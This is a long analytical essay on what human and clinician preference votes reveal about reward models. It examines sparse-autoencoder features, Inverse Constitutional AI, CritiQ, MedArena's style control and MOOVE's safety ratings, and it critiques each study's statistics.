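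A large effect can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Raters probably disliked irrelevant advice rather than sustainability itself. In one pair, a user asked how to build a website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. But a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it. As with Broker A's dividend yield, the effect depends on something the regression leaves out, in this case the question.

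### Reversing a thousand votes

Because each feature has a value for every pair, a developer can find the votes behind an unwanted preference and change them. In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one model typically refused a toxic or sexual request while the other complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and trained a new reward model. The two Arena releases they used held about 240,000 votes before filtering.

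On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The paper reports this gain of about 37 percentage points as 37%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, which include mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error of the original model's accuracy.

The original model did much worse than guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. A small set of votes seems to account for much of that preference. The new model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues tested only the reward model and did not train a chatbot on it.

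Reversing votes in bulk overrules raters without anyone checking each case. One of the strongest examples in the paper is a refusal to write an interview in which the survivor of a plane crash hints that she ate the others. Some people would call the refusal prudent, and others a poor response to a request for dark fiction. The method makes it easy to find such votes, but someone still has to decide which are wrong. For a specialised dataset, an expert should decide after reading at least a sample of the pairs.

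### Would this work on experts' votes?

We should not expect the figures above to hold for medicine or finance. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate preferences on such questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Many questions that people ask doctors also have objectively correct answers.

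*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) shows in a small test that embeddings can badly miss a clinical error. It used three embedding models to measure the similarity between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour", where 1 means identical. The scores were 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, and the model adapted to medicine gave the highest. That model was much better than the others at matching "Renal cell carcinoma" with its abbreviation, so adapting it to medicine helped with terminology but not with negation.

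A sparse autoencoder makes this worse, because its training rewards reconstructing large differences between embeddings. If two embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − similarity). That is 0.08 for the two tumour phrases in the medical model, compared with 1 for two texts with a similarity of 0.5. In a full-length answer, one missing "no" would presumably move the embedding even less. With only 32 features, the network will probably represent formatting and tone instead, and physicians who voted against a dangerous answer may appear to have rejected it for another reason. The obvious remedy is to measure accuracy separately, for example with experts' own ratings, and add it to the regression alongside length.

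All these effects are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and which model wrote an answer is a likely confounder. If the most accurate medical chatbot also uses the most headings, a preference for its accuracy may look like a preference for headings. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data and compared its performance on each pair with and without that pair in training. In PRISM, the strongest influence on performance was which language models had written the two answers. The reward model had learned to recognise the style of models that usually win, and it did badly on new pairs in which a usually unpopular model won. Drawing both answers from the same model, as Community Alignment did, avoids this confounder.

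Sample size is another obstacle. If four of 32 features are active per pair, the average feature is active in one pair out of eight, or about 196 of MedArena's 1,571 votes. To be significant after correcting for 32 tests, such a feature would need a win-rate gap of roughly 23 points. Of the 22 Arena features that remained after the naming step, only refusal has an effect that large. With so few votes, the method would at best find clinicians' strongest preferences, so a criterion missing from its results might still matter to them.

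Experts may also differ, as the two brokers did. Movva and colleagues handled this in Community Alignment by giving each rater a separate weight on a feature. Raters disagreed most about paragraphs and lists. On average they strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Estimating separate weights takes many votes from each person, but MedArena has between four and five per clinician.

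### Building the reward from the features

In the work described so far, the features explain choices, and the reward model remains a separate, opaque system. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward itself with a design they call SARM:

reward = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

They keep the lower half of an open language model, Llama 3, and attach a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations on general web text. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has about 65,000 features, of which 192 are active for any answer. They then freeze the autoencoder and train the layers below it, together with the weights w, on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Afterwards, GPT-4o names the features from passages that activate them.

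SARM's main advantage over a conventional reward model is that a developer can change the weight of a single feature. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely linked to safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly moved for everything else. SARM does not seem to be less accurate than a conventional reward model. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on a Llama model of the same original size. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer lowered the score to 68.4.

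The feature names may be inaccurate, though. Feature 60427, which adds to the reward, is supposed to represent ethical considerations, but it activates on a chatbot's stock offer to answer further questions as well as on a warning against asking for sensitive information by email. A developer who raised its weight to encourage ethical answers might also get more of these offers. Because SARM's reward is a weighted sum, it also has the weakness of the additive formula for the clinician who required both a correct diagnosis and a correct dose, unless a single feature captures the combination.

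SARM needs a lot of preference data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *SparseRM* to learn from about 1,000 labelled examples, which is closer to what a team of experts could supply. They run preferred and rejected answers through a language model with an existing sparse autoencoder and count how often each feature is active in each group. They keep the 128 features that lean most towards preferred answers and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal numbers, so each answer gets 256 values that measure how far it points in each direction. A small network with less than 1% of the trainable parameters of an ordinary reward model turns these values into a score. The language model stays unchanged.

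SparseRM predicted 94.4% of preferences correctly on one safety dataset, 90.2% on another and 93.6% on a test of truthfulness. But replacing the selected directions with random ones still gave 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, so, as with Dawes's random weights, the high accuracy is little evidence for the selected features. A version that used all the internal numbers without an autoencoder was as accurate or slightly more so. SparseRM did better by 0.3 to 1.2 points when the team used each reward model to select training data for a language model. This small advantage might not appear again if the experiment were repeated.

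Another weakness of the selection step is that it counts how often features are active without controlling for length. The regression of Movva and colleagues does control for it. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward answers with 1,000 low-reward ones, and the high-reward answers were also longer. Features chosen this way may simply indicate length.

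Pairs that differ in only one respect avoid this problem. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers with headings, lists and bold type, then remove only the formatting. They looked for features that responded consistently to the change and set the ten best to zero inside six already trained reward models. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of a test for style bias. Since the intervention changed the scores, the features were affecting the reward, not just correlated with it.

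A medical team could do the same with pairs that differ only in a dose, to see whether a reward model responds to the error. If no feature responds, the reward model might still do so. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, sparse autoencoders lose some information, and part of the reward remains unexplained even when every feature is counted. The simplest check is to compare the reward model's scores for the two answers.

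## Writing the criteria as sentences: Inverse Constitutional AI and CritiQ

A sparse autoencoder finds numerical features first, and a language model names them afterwards. Another approach starts with words, by showing a language model which answer won and asking for a rule that would explain the result. This builds on constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process by starting with the choices and looking for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce them.

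### From choices to a list

The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair of answers, with the winner marked, and proposes several principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. Many proposals are near-duplicates, so the algorithm turns them into embeddings and sorts them into clusters.
3. It picks one principle at random from each cluster and drops the rest.
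4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records a vote for the first answer, the second answer or neither.
5. The algorithm compares these votes with the raters' choices. It discards principles that don't help and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

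To test the finished list, a language model reads it together with each pair and picks a winner. The measure of success is

agreement = (pairs where the model picks the rater's choice) / (all pairs)

Random guessing would match 50% of the choices. High agreement on ordinary data is weak evidence that the list helps, because developers have already trained these models on human preferences, and the models reproduce most choices without any list. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons of answers to general instructions. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices when told only to pick the better answer, and with 66% when given a list derived from 65 other reversed pairs. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for deriving the list and 324 for testing it, agreement rose from 34% without the list to 61% with it.

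These results come from an earlier generation of models, and they depended on which model read the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing on the reversed choices when it used the lists GPT-4o had written. The results also depended heavily on steps 4 and 5. When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random draw from the clusters, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 66% to 41%, so most of the raw proposals were probably poor.

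The first step, proposing principles, is the weak point because the later steps can discard a principle but not improve it. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many proposed principles applied only to the pair they came from. One was to favour the answer that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Their first revision of the algorithm prompts the model for more general principles and keeps the one nearest the centre of each cluster. The second also groups the pairs before the model proposes any principles. It subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair, much as Movva and colleagues did, and gives the model three similar pairs at a time.

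| Test data | Original algorithm | First revision | Second revision | Unrelated principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs in which GPT-4o rewrote one answer to follow a known principle | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| 500 pairs with clearly different ratings | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| 500 ordinary pairs about harmlessness | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

The gain in the first row is one pair out of 50, and the last row shows no gain. On those ordinary pairs, a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, came within about four points of the extracted ones. More than half of the margin over guessing therefore did not come from the extracted principles. Henneking and Beger also put extracted principles into the prompt of a small Llama model, but its answers did not improve. It won 47% of comparisons with the same model without the principles.

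### Experts and non-experts in MultiPref

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, turned the algorithm into a toolkit for measuring which traits raters favour. It can discover traits or test a fixed list. For each trait, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in their experiments) decides which answer shows more of it, and the toolkit compares these decisions with the raters' choices:

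strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and here it equals twice the rate of agreement minus one. Strength is relevance times κ. If one answer is more verbose in 80% of pairs and raters choose it in 70% of those, κ is 0.4 and strength is 0.32. A negative strength means raters tend to reject the trait.

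The team applied this to 10,000 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair. The experts and non-experts each have two figures, which come from separate sets of votes.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
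| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts favoured the same surface traits as non-experts, but less strongly. The team suggests that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. Noisier voting by experts would produce much the same pattern, because random votes pull every effect towards zero, and four of the five effects are smaller among experts by a similar proportion (12% to 16%).

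The judges differed most on these five traits. Factual correctness, which the toolkit also tests, is not among them, so experts can't have rewarded it much more than non-experts did, at least to the extent that Gemini identified the correct answers. Hiring experts will probably reduce the preference for long answers only modestly.

### A list is not yet a rule

A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) shows this gap by dividing the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor combines those votes into a verdict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and picks the better answer, so nobody can see how it resolved a conflict.

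Suppose clinicians' votes have produced the three principles below, and two answers advise the parent of a feverish infant. Answer A gives the right dose in two blunt sentences, while answer B is well organised and reassuring but gives the wrong dose.

| Principle | Accuracy on past pairs where it applied | Vote on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Select the answer with the correct dose | 80% | A |
| Select the better-organised answer | 60% | B |
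| Select the more reassuring answer | 58% | B |

A majority vote picks B, two to one. A priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks A. Both are reasonable ways to use the list, and an LLM judge might pick either answer. But a reward model trained to prefer B would learn to tolerate a wrong dose, while one trained to prefer A would learn to penalise it.

Clifford and colleagues measured how often such differences matter. They took choices from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, extracted principles with six language models, and selected 30 principles for each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model. With the same principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of unseen pairs, so the way the principles were combined changed the winner on more than a quarter of pairs.

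ICAI+, a refined version of the algorithm, tests each proposed principle on a small sample and discards the weak ones. A language model rewrites the middling ones after seeing where they succeeded and failed. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the user asked for brevity.

| Way of combining the principles | Agreement with raters, original | Agreement with raters, refined | Agreement with LLM judge, original | Agreement with LLM judge, refined |
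|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees added together | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the LLM judge reproduced raters' choices better than any of the transparent rules. Clifford and colleagues think the judge fills in vague or missing principles with its own preferences. If so, part of its accuracy comes from those preferences rather than from the list. The refined principles nearly close the gap, which supports this explanation. A developer who uses them can replace the judge with a simple vote count and lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

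The single decision tree did worst, possibly because a tree small enough to read tends to behave like a priority vote. A tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles exactly (for odd d), but only 2d + 1 to reproduce a priority vote. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 end points compared with 59. With the refined principles, the tree and the priority vote agreed on 95.5% of pairs.

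Language models also disagree about what a single principle means. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. One model judging the same pair twice agreed with itself 81% of the time. Weak models account for part of this gap. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of votes with the original principles, while every pairing that included the small GPT-5.4 nano fell below 68%. The margins of error on these pairings are wide, from about 7 to 17 points, but better models might well reduce the disagreement, though they would also have to become more consistent with themselves.

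A developer also can't simply pick the principles with the best individual scores. When they applied, the 30 principles selected with DeepSeek on AlpacaEval matched the training choices 88% of the time on average. But half of them applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs, and their average accuracy on new pairs was 59%. Refinement produced principles that applied more widely and were somewhat more accurate, but it raised the LLM judge's agreement with raters by only one point. A new principle adds little if others on the list already cover the same ground.

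### CritiQ: choosing what a model learns from

*CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to selecting texts for training a language model. Its raters compared documents instead of answers. They judged 25 pairs for Python code and 30 each for mathematics and logical reasoning.

Two language models then search for criteria that fit these few choices. The worker, Qwen2.5-72B, judges each pair by one criterion at a time and may decline if the criterion doesn't apply. The manager, GPT-4o, writes and revises the criteria. It starts with up to 20 criteria that did well on the human pairs, chosen from 342 that another model had extracted from papers about datasets.

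In mathematics and logic, a criterion stays if the worker's judgments match the raters' at least 80% of the time, and the manager replaces it if they match 70% or less. The manager revises a criterion in between by reading each pair the worker got wrong, along with the worker's reasoning, and rewriting the description. The new wording replaces the old only if it is at least as accurate. For example, the manager rewrote a criterion about efficient algorithms so that the worker would ignore it when comparing configuration files. After three to five rounds, a majority vote among the best criteria decides each pair.

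Guo and colleagues then had the worker label 25,000 further pairs per domain in this way and trained a small Bradley–Terry model, the scorer, on the labels. They tested the vote and the scorer on human choices that neither had seen:

| Method | Code (193 pairs) | Mathematics (70 pairs) | Logic (134 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker simply asked which text is better | 82.0% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| One ready-made criterion, educational value | 85.4% | 68.6% | 84.3% |
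| Vote among CritiQ's criteria | 89.3% | 84.6% | 88.1% |
| Scorer | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.2% |

Fitting the criteria to the human pairs was essential. When the manager listed criteria without the stock of 342 criteria or any revision, average accuracy was 75.9%, the same as when the worker was asked directly which text was better. In code and logic, however, accuracy with educational value alone was within about four points of accuracy with the full set of criteria.

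The vote also beat an LLM judge that saw all the criteria in one prompt, by 87.3% to 83.5% on average. Clifford and colleagues found the opposite with their original principles. CritiQ's criteria had already passed a demanding accuracy test and included instructions about when to ignore them, so they probably left less for the judge to interpret.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works. The raters were the paper's own authors, and the test set includes only pairs on which all three agreed, which are likely easier. They also worked from written guidelines, which for code favoured educational value, good structure and useful comments. CritiQ was therefore partly recovering stated criteria, which is easier than finding implicit ones. Thirty pairs are also too few to measure any one criterion's accuracy precisely. If a criterion gets 24 of them right, its true accuracy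 could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%, and choosing the best of many candidates favours those that scored well by chance.

Guo and colleagues then checked whether the selected texts were useful. They scored the texts in the source collections, sampled them with a probability that rose with the score, and continued training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the sample. For comparison, they trained the same model on random samples from the same collections.

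| Average score on | Before further training | After random texts | After selected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coding tests | 38.8 | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Stricter versions of those tests | 32.4 | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Three mathematics tests | 22.7 | 22.2 | 26.0 |
| Two logic tests | 32.7 | 30.1 | 34.4 |

Training on the selected texts helped in every domain, while training on random texts in mathematics and logic left the model slightly worse than before. The advantage in coding shrank from 9.7 points to 4.1 on the stricter tests. These scores serve as the outcome measure, as patients' survival did in Einhorn's study. But Guo and colleagues did not train a model on texts selected for educational value alone, so we can't tell how much of the benefit depended on the newly mined criteria.

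### Is the principle the reason?

A principle can reproduce choices without being the reason for them. On PRISM, Findeis and colleagues tested the instruction to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of pairs and matched 58% of the choices, though presumably few people wanted an answer that was too long. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that such a match is only a correlation.

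Very different lists of principles can also reproduce people's choices about equally well. Clifford and colleagues used two language models to extract principles from PRISM. DeepSeek's list, which included showing understanding of the user's concern, reproduced 65.7% of unseen choices. GPT-4o mini's list, which included giving practical advice about cash flow, reproduced 66.0%.

New votes on pairs where the two lists disagree would show which list predicts better, but a third explanation could still account for both. A stronger test is to change the property itself. For example, a team could lengthen an answer without adding information, then randomly assign raters to compare either the original or the longer version with the same rival answer. If length is a reason for their choices, the longer version should win more often. This design rules out the other differences between the answers,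 and the edit doesn't stand out because each rater sees only one version.

Such an experiment is feasible even with experts. A team would need roughly 170 independent votes on each version, spread over many questions, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 65%. MedArena collected several times as many. Editing the answers is harder than collecting the votes. An editor can pad an answer or change a dose without altering the rest, but can't make the answer show better clinical judgment without also changing what it recommends.

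## What clinicians' votes reveal: MedArena and MOOVE

Most of the votes discussed in the last two sections came from people judging answers to general questions. MedArena and MOOVE instead collect clinicians' votes on medical answers. MOOVE has many more votes, and its clinicians also rate both answers, so researchers can check each vote against the voter's own ratings.

MedArena verifies users in the United States by their national provider number or through Doximity, a professional network for doctors. Users elsewhere submit credentials, which the site does not check. The site picks two models at random from a pool of twelve. Clinicians can choose one answer, call a tie, or reject both. About a third of the questions ask for medical knowledge, another third concern treatment, and a fifth describe a case to diagnose. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician asks a follow-up question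 before voting, so the vote covers the whole exchange.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

MedArena's leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model instead of one per answer. A model that writes attractive but mediocre answers could rank too high on it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for this on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, and Wu and colleagues adapted it for MedArena. The correction adds differences in style to the formula:

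P(A preferred) = σ(score of A's model − score of B's model + γ1 × length difference + γ2 × bold difference + …)

The fit estimates the scores and the style coefficients γ together, so a model's score reflects how often it wins when the two answers are equal in style. Each style difference is proportional:

difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

The formula gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words, because a 20-word difference is proportionally smaller between longer answers. Wu and colleagues then put all the differences on a common scale, so that each coefficient shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

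| Style feature | Clinicians on MedArena | 95% interval | Visitors to Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 0.019 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 0.031 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 0.249 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | – |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 0.024 |

The coefficient for bold text is 0.631, which means that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text has a 65% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model that matches it on every other measured feature.

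Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't meaningfully contribute to perceived quality once other factors are controlled. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others (p < 0.0001), but the coefficient on length in this regression is small and not statistically significant.

1,571 votes are too few to support that conclusion. Within the interval, a lead of one standard deviation in length could give an answer anywhere from a 48% to a 58% chance of winning. The interval also contains 0.249, the coefficient for visitors to Chatbot Arena, where length mattered more than any other style feature, so clinicians may care about length as much as the public does.

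The estimated effect of length also depends on the other terms in the regression. Long answers have more room for formatting, so the regression splits the effect between the two. In LMSYS's data, the coefficient on lists was 0.111 when the regression controlled only for formatting, and it fell to 0.031 when length was added. Length is also hard to separate from the models' scores, especially if one model nearly always writes more than its rivals.

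The opposite signs for bold text and lists are another reason for caution, and it would be rash to conclude from them that clinicians dislike lists. Chatbots often write lists in which every item begins with a bold phrase, and when two features are correlated, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one. An answer that leads by one standard deviation on both gains only 0.232, which gives it a 56% chance of winning. Wu and colleagues' counting method may also link the two features, because it counts a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk comes before a space, and the asterisks that close a bold phrase usually come before a space too. The method doesn't count numbered lists.

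Even a precise coefficient would show only an association. In LMSYS's example, reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better, in which case controlling for length understates the benefit of the reasoning. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which later extended the method to positive and negative tone, has the same limitation. The experiments described in a later section avoid it by changing only the style.

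Style control hardly changed MedArena's ranking. The models' scores with and without it correlate at 0.96. On Chatbot Arena it moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. The top of MedArena's table did change, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led GPT-4o by 20 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 17 afterwards, though the margins of error are wide enough that neither order is secure. (The paper's text has Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking falling to third place, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but the table omits Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

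Votes that produce a stable ranking can still be unsafe to train on. The ranking depends on how models differ on average, while a reward model learns from individual answers. If bold text raises an answer's chance of winning, a reward model can learn to reward it even when every language model in the pool uses the same amount of bold text on average.

### What 153 written reasons can show

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort clinicians' 153 written reasons for their votes into five categories. Depth and detail was the most common, with about a third of the reasons. About a fifth concerned accuracy and a tenth references, and the rest fell under presentation or a miscellaneous category.

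These shares don't measure how much clinicians care about each criterion. A clinician explaining a vote will usually name a difference between the two answers. If both models usually get the medicine right, accuracy will seldom come up, however much clinicians care about it. The same problem arises in the dataset where every answer gives the correct dose.

Writing a reason was also optional, and the clinicians who wrote one may differ from those who didn't. If the reasons came from a random sample of votes, the share citing depth would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points. Without that assumption, the 50 or so comments about depth show only that depth was the main reason for between 3% and 94% of all votes.

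The sorting is also rough. Each comment goes into one category, although one clinician praised an answer both for its formatting and for having more information. A complaint that an answer cited a nonexistent source counts under references, though it also concerns accuracy. *MedArena.ai* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2025), a set of slides about the platform, presents an earlier sorting of 115 reasons. In that sorting, a comment that both answers had misidentified a structure in a neuron appears under depth and specificity, even though it describes a factual error.

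The comments are more useful as suggestions about what to measure. One clinician preferred an answer because it explained what to do if the patient had psoriasis. "Detail" may therefore mean covering the circumstances that change the treatment, which a character count can't measure. The slides include a similar example, a question about how often a stented thigh artery stays open. Gemini's answer gave a rate for each type of stent, while GPT-4o's described the rate as variable and listed factors that affect it. The slides describe Gemini's answer as more concise and more useful in practice. A team could ask clinicians to mark such details in a sample of the 1,418 votes without comments, then test whether the marks predict the choice better than length does.

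Any such test should also account for the type of question. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for votes on clinical documentation, while presentation and clarity made up 60% for communication with patients. These percentages must come from small counts, but if the difference is real, a single weight for clarity would be too low for letters to patients and too high for clinical notes.

### Checking votes against the voter's own ratings

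MedArena can't show whether a clinician voted for the safer answer, because nobody rated the answers. Elhassan and colleagues can examine this on MOOVE, which has ratings as well as votes. MOOVE had collected 26,804 pairwise choices between answers from 13 models, and more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries took part. On its rating scale, −2 means dangerous or materially misleading, −1 means notable problems, 0 means mixed, +1 means good with minor problems and +2 means strong. Elhassan and colleagues count −1 and −2 as failures, and they conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety.

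Two of their measures compare a vote with the same clinician's ratings. For each criterion,

Δ = rating of the chosen answer − rating of the rejected answer

contradiction rate = share of comparisons with Δ < 0

non-informativeness rate = share of comparisons with Δ ≤ 0

They calculated both rates on the 5,168 clinical comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of the total. For harmlessness, the contradiction rate was 4.0% and the non-informativeness rate was 46.0%. For accuracy, the rates were 2.1% and 39.0%. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria, which also include clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty.

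The non-informativeness rate combines ties with contradictions, although the two mean very different things. Subtracting one rate from the other separates them:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Tie | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

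When clinicians rated one answer as more harmless than the other, they chose it 93% of the time, compared with 97% for accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety, at least for safety as rated by the same clinicians.

The ties are harder to interpret. If two answers about an insect bite both earn +2 on every safety criterion and the clinician picks the clearer one, that vote counts as non-informative, though there is nothing wrong with it. A tie at −2 means the clinician had to choose between two dangerous answers. The non-informativeness rate treats these cases alike. It also depends on how coarse the scale is, since two answers rated +1 may still differ slightly in safety.

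For training, though, ties on harmlessness provide no signal about safety. They occurred in 42.0% of comparisons, so a developer who wants a reward model to recognise danger has far fewer useful votes than the total number cast.

The close match between votes and ratings may also be partly artificial, because the same clinician supplied both. A clinician who has just chosen answer A may rate it higher on everything, either from a good overall impression or to stay consistent. Ratings from a second clinician would remove this effect but add disagreement between clinicians. Clinicians on MOOVE agreed moderately about harmlessness and less about accuracy. A team using independent ratings would therefore probably get figures lower than 93% and 97%.

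### Do clinicians reward surface over safety?

Elhassan and colleagues also argue that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. They sorted the measured properties of the answers into three groups and fitted a separate logistic regression to each, using the differences between the two answers. They measured how well each regression fitted the votes with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

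pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the regression / log-likelihood of guessing)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the clinicians' choices. Guessing gives every choice a probability of 50% and scores 0, while a regression that predicted every choice with certainty would score 1. The last column below converts each result into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the clinicians' choices.

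| Features in the regression | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Surface: length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Behaviour: refusing or escalating | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these features | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper adds up the first three results and reports each as a share of the total, which gives 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface. But the total is 1.139, more than the 0.731 obtained with all the features together. The groups overlap because answers with better ratings on safety also tend to be clearer and more complete.

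The safety ratings alone give a fit of 0.551, the surface features alone give 0.588, and the two together give 0.731. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features therefore raises the fit by 0.143, and adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises it by 0.180. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the full model's fit, is overlap that could be attributed to either group, so the regressions would look much the same whether clinicians voted mainly for safety or mainly for good writing.

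Calling the second group "surface" is also questionable. Length is a surface feature, and perhaps clarity is too, but completeness often concerns clinical substance. For example, an answer about a feverish six-week-old may give accurate advice on keeping the baby comfortable but fail to say that the baby needs urgent medical attention. That omission could be fatal, and a clinician might well record it under completeness.

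Omissions like this are common in medical advice from language models. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice in consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists, counts harm from what an answer leaves out as well as from what it recommends. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in that study, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). In *IatroBench* (2026), where a language model did the scoring, all six models tested had worse average scores for harmful omissions than for harmful advice. If Elhassan and colleagues had put completeness in the safety group, the small lead of the surface features might well have disappeared.

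Refusals and escalation, meaning referral to more urgent or specialist care, each occurred in fewer than 8% of answers in every breakdown the paper gives. A feature that seldom differs between two answers can't explain many votes, however strongly clinicians react when it does, so the tiny result for these two doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to them.

Elhassan and colleagues repeated the analysis within specialties. The surface share ranged from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology, which they took as confirmation that expertise doesn't protect clinicians from fluent writing. The overlap affects these shares in the same way. MOOVE has no lay raters, so it can't show whether experts resist fluent writing more than other people do. In MultiPref, experts favoured length and formatting a little less than non-experts did.

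### Why a preferred model can still be unsafe

The paper's other argument rests on a comparison of whole models. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first in clinicians' preferences, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures. Llama 3.3 70B ranked eleventh of twelve, with a failure rate of 6.8%. Such gaps can seem to prove that clinicians overlook danger.

But each vote compares two answers to the same question, whereas a model's failure rate depends on which questions it received, and the models on MOOVE received different ones. Models that can read images had to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In that category, 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology.

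The two measures could therefore diverge even if clinicians always chose the safer answer. For example, model X might receive hard questions, on which it fails 40% of the time and its rivals fail 60%, while model Z receives easy ones, on which it fails 5% of the time and its rivals fail 2%. When only one answer in a pair is safe, X usually wins and Z usually loses. X will therefore tend to rank higher, although it fails eight times as often as Z. Elhassan and colleagues warn in a note to their table that the models faced different tasks, but they still present the gap between preference and failure rates as their central finding.

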